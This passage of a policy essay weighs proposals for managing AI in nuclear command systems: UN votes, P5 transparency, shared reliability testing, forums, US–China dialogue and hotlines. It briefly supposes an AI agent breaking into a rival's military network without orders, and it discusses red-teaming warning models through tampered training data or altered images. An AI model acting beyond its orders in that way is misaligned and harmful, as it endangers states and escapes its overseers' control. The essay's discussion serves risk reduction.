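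The calculation may be most useful for comparing designs. An analyst who cannot say whether a system's risk is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000 may still be able to show that adding an independent sensor lowers that risk or that removing a human check raises it.

### A problem for the moratorium

Saltini and Pan extend their criticism of fixed rules from human control to "the exclusion of certain types of frontier AI systems", which they say creates a false sense of security. The moratorium Saltini proposed in November 2023 was an exclusion of this kind. They do not mention her change of position in the article, and in her February 2025 brief she recommends thresholds without a moratorium.

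The two positions partly overlap. Under the numerical limit, a state whose system failed the test might have to remove a high-risk AI model, so an assessment could still lead to exclusion. A pause could also make sense while analysts worked out how to do the assessment. The article does not defend the moratorium on those grounds, but the difficulty of calculating the risk makes the earlier proposal look better than its author seemed to think a year later.

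### The General Assembly vote

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had introduced and which endorsed human control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Among the P5, China abstained, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The other votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea.

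In the UN General Assembly's legally non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demand human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. This is much broader than the US–China sentence from Lima. They also urge nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put the principle into practice, and to inform other countries about them voluntarily. The preamble mentions hallucinations and automation bias, both of which concern Saltini, but the resolution sets no safety target.

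The three Western states said in a joint explanation, France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their 2022 commitment to human control. The complaint has some basis, because the only benefits the resolution describes concern disarmament and risk reduction. Some states without nuclear weapons shared the complaint. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Australia made a similar criticism but voted in favour.

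Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore think tank, suspect that the nuclear-armed states also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct. They report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. The United States was wary of international rules at the time. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, and warned of a "global governance regime" for the technology. France and Britain were not among the five states that voted against that resolution, so they seem to have objected only to the nuclear text.

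Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It called the initiative premature and said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also argued that, because countries have no agreed definition of AI or human control, commitments would be open to many interpretations.

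Switzerland supported the resolution but complained that the text did not deal with what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The Lima statement has the same gap. One government could take human control to mean that people check every warning, while another could take it to mean only that the leader gives the order.

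## Transparency, dialogue and shared testing among the five states

Governments could clear up some of this ambiguity by telling each other how they actually use AI in their nuclear systems. Saltini returned to this point in February 2026 at *The nuclear–AI nexus*, an online briefing by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) paraphrases her as saying that a state that cannot tell how AI affects a rival's decisions may assume the worst and keep its own forces on alert, which makes disarmament harder.

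Most of her cooperative measures date from the November 2023 report. They would give the five states a better idea of each other's plans, worries and testing, but would not stop a state from putting AI into NC3.

### Reports and fears

Saltini's simplest proposal is that each of the five states use the national reports it already submits to NPT meetings to describe how it manages the risks of AI in the nuclear field, especially in decision-making. She gives no template, but a state might usefully list the NC3 functions it keeps free of deep learning, name the office that approves new AI tools, and say whether each tool has an independent backup. This would make rivals less likely to overestimate how much the state has automated, without revealing the design of any sensor or program.

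France, Russia and the United States all mentioned human control in their reports to the 2026 review conference, so governments are willing to use these reports to address the subject. But promising human control does not establish how a state would deal with a false warning. Outsiders would also have trouble checking any plan for doing so. They could compare an American report with public budgets and contracts, but they have far less to compare a Chinese or Russian report with, even though they would learn the most from those.

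Saltini takes her second measure, "fear mapping", from Oleg Shakirov, who wrote the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), the Russian country study for her project. In Shakirov's version, states list everything they fear about AI in nuclear command, analyse each fear and work out how to avoid the danger. Saltini proposes that the five states tell each other and states without nuclear weapons which AI developments worry them. UNIDIR or the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could design the exercise and collate the results.

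China, for example, might say that it fears software that finds its mobile missiles. The United States could then explain what its software does, or at least learn which projects alarm Beijing most. States would disclose their worries rather than their systems, but even a worry can reveal a weakness. A government that admits to fearing submarine-tracking software hints that its submarines may be easier to find than it would like. Some governments would probably leave out their most serious fears and exaggerate others to improve their bargaining position.

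AI researchers and policymakers can misunderstand each other because they use the same words differently. Organisers noticed this in a tabletop exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), in which AI researchers and policy specialists advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. To researchers, "explainable" AI means technical methods that make a model's workings more visible. Policymakers often mean that an expert can tell them how the model reached its conclusion. A leader who hears that a warning system is explainable might therefore expect an explanation of its conclusions that no expert can give.

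Shakirov suggests adding AI terms to the P5's existing glossary of nuclear terms. This modest step would partly address Russia's complaint at the UN in 2025 that states have no agreed definition of AI or human control.

### Talks about reliability

Saltini also wants the five states to hold regular talks about how AI affects nuclear decisions and to share methods for making AI systems reliable. They could compare ways to measure hallucination, protect training data from tampering or teach operators to question a system's output. Each state would reveal how it tests its systems but not how they performed. The aim is to help prevent accidents in the other states, because a Russian false alarm endangers the United States as much as an American one does.

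Players in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise saw that better testing makes a rival's warning system safer and that common measurements help states understand each other. They also saw that a state that shares too much helps its rival build better weapons. These effects are hard to separate, because a method for finding errors in a model that detects missiles might also improve a model that finds targets.

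Saltini proposes two kinds of talks between the US and China and between the US and Russia. In track 1, officials would discuss human control and the danger of relying too much on automation. In track 2, experts outside government would work on practical ways to keep people in charge of real systems and on rigorous tests of reliability. AI companies, which know the newest models best, would advise these experts.

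The division makes sense because an expert can describe how a system might fail without committing a government to anything. But Chinese and Russian experts may have little freedom to discuss their countries' systems, and the work is wasted if officials ignore it. Companies also have a conflict of interest if they help write safety rules for armed forces that buy their AI. UNIDIR (2026) was looking for companies to help develop a framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI, and taking part would not commit them to anything.

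### What could a joint laboratory test?

Saltini's most demanding proposal is a central red-teaming laboratory where countries would jointly test their AI applications for vulnerabilities. She describes it in one sentence and cites no source for it, though she cites the Institute for Security and Technology for the related idea of standard red-teaming methods.

The laboratory would defeat its own purpose if the five states brought their actual NC3 software. A red team looks for inputs that fool a system. If a Russian team found a way to hide a missile from an American warning model, Russia could use it in an attack, and the United States could not be sure that the team had reported everything it found. Even if the team failed to fool the model, the test might reveal how faint a signal the model can detect.

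The five could share less than that:

| What they share | What rivals could learn | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as ways to count false alarms or simulate tampered data | How carefully each state tests | A common minimum standard |
| Test cases, such as invented sensor data | Which failures each state thinks plausible | Tests that each state runs at home on its own systems |
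| A stand-in model that no state uses in NC3 | Some of each other's attack techniques | Joint practice in finding and fixing faults |
| Real NC3 models | Detection limits and usable weaknesses | Direct evidence of reliability, at a price no state is likely to pay |

Old false alarms would make good test cases because they are already public. The five states could recreate the sunlight that a Soviet warning system registered as missiles in the 1983 Petrov incident, or the training tape that set off an American false alarm in 1979, and vary the weather, the sensors and the number of missiles. If they published a fixed set of cases, developers could train their models to pass it. It would be better to share the method for generating cases and let each state produce new ones in private.

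A state that tests at home still has to convince its rivals that it did. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology project suggested "zero-knowledge" reviews, which use a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might first publish a sealed fingerprint of its model. It could then prove, without revealing the model, that the model with that fingerprint had raised false alarms on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless test signals. But the proof would not show that the same model was running in the command centre, and a state could publish its good scores and withhold the bad ones.

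The stand-in could be an image-recognition model that anyone can download. Teams from the five states would tamper with its training data or alter satellite images to fool it, then compare defences. This carries some risk because an attack that works on one model often works on similar ones, so the teams might start with attacks that researchers have already published. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that much of the technology is developed commercially. The technology's standards and testing practices are therefore already partly public, and easier to put into an agreement than those of a classified programme.

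A limited version of the proposal therefore looks feasible, and most of it does not need a laboratory. Each state could learn from it that its rivals know how to test a warning system, but not whether they have tested the one they use.

### Choosing a forum

In her February 2025 brief, Saltini found no forum devoted to AI and nuclear weapons, so she looked for places to add the subject. Each has a different use:

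- The NPT includes states without nuclear weapons, which she thinks should have a say because the stakes are so high.
- The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring in companies and academics, but cover all military AI.
- Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) is an informal initiative led by the United States. One of its subgroups had begun to discuss AI in nuclear decision-making, and it could also consider how AI might help verify disarmament.
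- US–China talks involve the two leading AI powers, and she thought they could be an ideal place to go beyond promises of human control.

NPT members had done little about the subject by then. A draft final document from the 2022 review conference noted that emerging technologies can affect the risk of nuclear use, but AI was not on the agenda. It was discussed at side events, including one that the United States organised in 2023 and two that Germany hosted in 2024.

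Saltini's brief does not mention the P5 process, a regular meeting of the five nuclear-weapon states. The process is small and would suit the talks about reliability methods that she proposed in 2023.

Saltini addresses the brief's recommendations to the European Union (EU). She suggests that it lead the debate, perhaps through a task force that would prepare findings on nuclear risk for the next REAIM summit. The EU could also submit a working paper calling for AI to be part of the 2026 NPT review, and fund research on which AI uses are dangerous enough to need a threshold.

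The research role fits the EU best. Saltini thinks the EU is well placed to lead because it passed the first comprehensive AI law, but that law exempts systems used only for military purposes. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the EU has no command system of its own to report on. The EU can still pay for work that the five might not pay for themselves. For example, the February 2026 briefing at which Saltini spoke was part of an EU-funded UNIDIR project.

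### Could talking about AI do harm?

Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford University, advised diplomats to be careful about adding AI to official nuclear talks. Rand (2024) wrote *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* after an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva where speakers repeatedly called for more discussion of AI. Many hoped that a shared interest in safety would revive cooperation.

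Rand feared that AI would become tied to existing disputes. Russia had already refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine. Similarly, a state might refuse to discuss AI in its command system until a rival agreed to cut certain missiles or aircraft, making both problems harder to solve. Vague talk about AI's revolutionary power might also feed an arms race.

Rand prefers a separate expert group, like the one governments set up to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would include technical specialists and start with narrow subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for treaty verification. The wider nuclear forums could take up its findings later.

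This objection applies to some of Saltini's proposals more than others. Shared red-teaming methods and reliability checks are the kind of narrow, technical subjects Rand recommends. Saltini's 2025 brief also suggests putting AI in general on the NPT agenda, which is much closer to what Rand warns against. Rand's alternative also has problems. By Rand's own account, the autonomous weapons group still had not agreed on definitions. And if experts discussed only treaty verification, they would leave out the warning systems and decision aids that could cause an accidental war.

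There is also a case for raising the subject in the NPT. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, want the treaty's members to take up emerging technologies despite debates they describe as polarised and increasingly stagnant. But that stagnation may make the NPT a poor place to start on a difficult new subject.

The 2026 review conference was a poor place to discuss AI. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reported that early in the conference the United States, supported by Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, argued that Iran's alleged violations of the treaty made it ineligible to hold office there. According to Perry World House, the conference ended in May without consensus, even though the chair had cut the draft outcome document to the treaty's most basic principles. A draft that short leaves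 little room for new commitments on AI.

This supports Rand's view of the forum, but it does not show that discussing AI makes nuclear disputes worse, because the conference had many other disputes. The five states could still discuss testing methods among themselves without needing the agreement of every NPT member.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China has endorsed some multilateral statements on AI but not others. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised safety risks from the most advanced AI. In May 2024 it did not join a ministerial statement in Seoul in which 27 states and the EU agreed to work on defining AI risk thresholds. That September it declined to sign the REAIM summit's Blueprint for Action, which France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported.

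Bilateral talks between China and the United States have gone further, though slowly. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI safety and risk management. Their leaders made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November, but in early 2025 Saltini still found it unclear whether the Geneva talks would continue.

AI came up again in September 2026, when China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States. The two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to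 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The visit did not clearly renew the 2024 nuclear pledge. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the Chinese summary as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the earlier pledge, but the new sentence is about AI in general. Lonergan also stresses that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has any means of enforcement or verification.

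On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be close to Saltini's idea of sharing reliability methods, although Bessent was not talking specifically about nuclear systems. Methods for finding hallucinations in a commercial model could still help an army that adapts the same kind of model.

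Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

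If that account is right, the agreement is broader than the 2024 pledge because it covers all military decisions, which would include nuclear ones. It is also weaker, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The evidence for it is less firm too, because it comes from one official's remarks in an interview, whereas both governments published matching summaries in 2024. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

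Rand's warning about linked disputes also applies here. Trade talks gave the two governments a reason to meet regularly, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt their discussion of AI.

### Hotlines and fail-safe reviews

Nikita Gryazin proposes two further measures in *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a July 2026 European Leadership Network commentary. Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others had just met in Rome and called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Gryazin takes the treaty proposal seriously but expects negotiations to be slow, and wants governments to start with measures they already know how to use.

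One measure is a hotline for AI-related incidents. If one country's AI agent broke into another country's military network without orders, a quick call could keep the victim from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. A hotline would help less if an AI warning system reported incoming missiles, because a government that had launched them would also deny it. The caller would need a reason to believe the person answering. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, stress regular contact for the new US–China incident line, and the regular talks Saltini proposes could provide that contact.

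The other measure is a fail-safe review, in which a state checks whether its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use still work after it adds AI. Reviewers would ask whether someone could corrupt the data, who is responsible for each step and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Gryazin wants states to repeat the reviews as their systems change, and wants leaders to know when AI has produced an assessment and to have the time and authority to reject it.

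Fail-safe reviews are easier to start than any of the cooperative measures Saltini lists, because a state can carry them out alone and keep the findings secret. A government benefits from finding a fault in its own warning system even if its rivals don't check theirs. But secret reviews don't reassure other states on their own. The national reports Saltini proposes could help if states used them to announce when they had carried out a review, which parts of the command system it covered and when they would do the next one.
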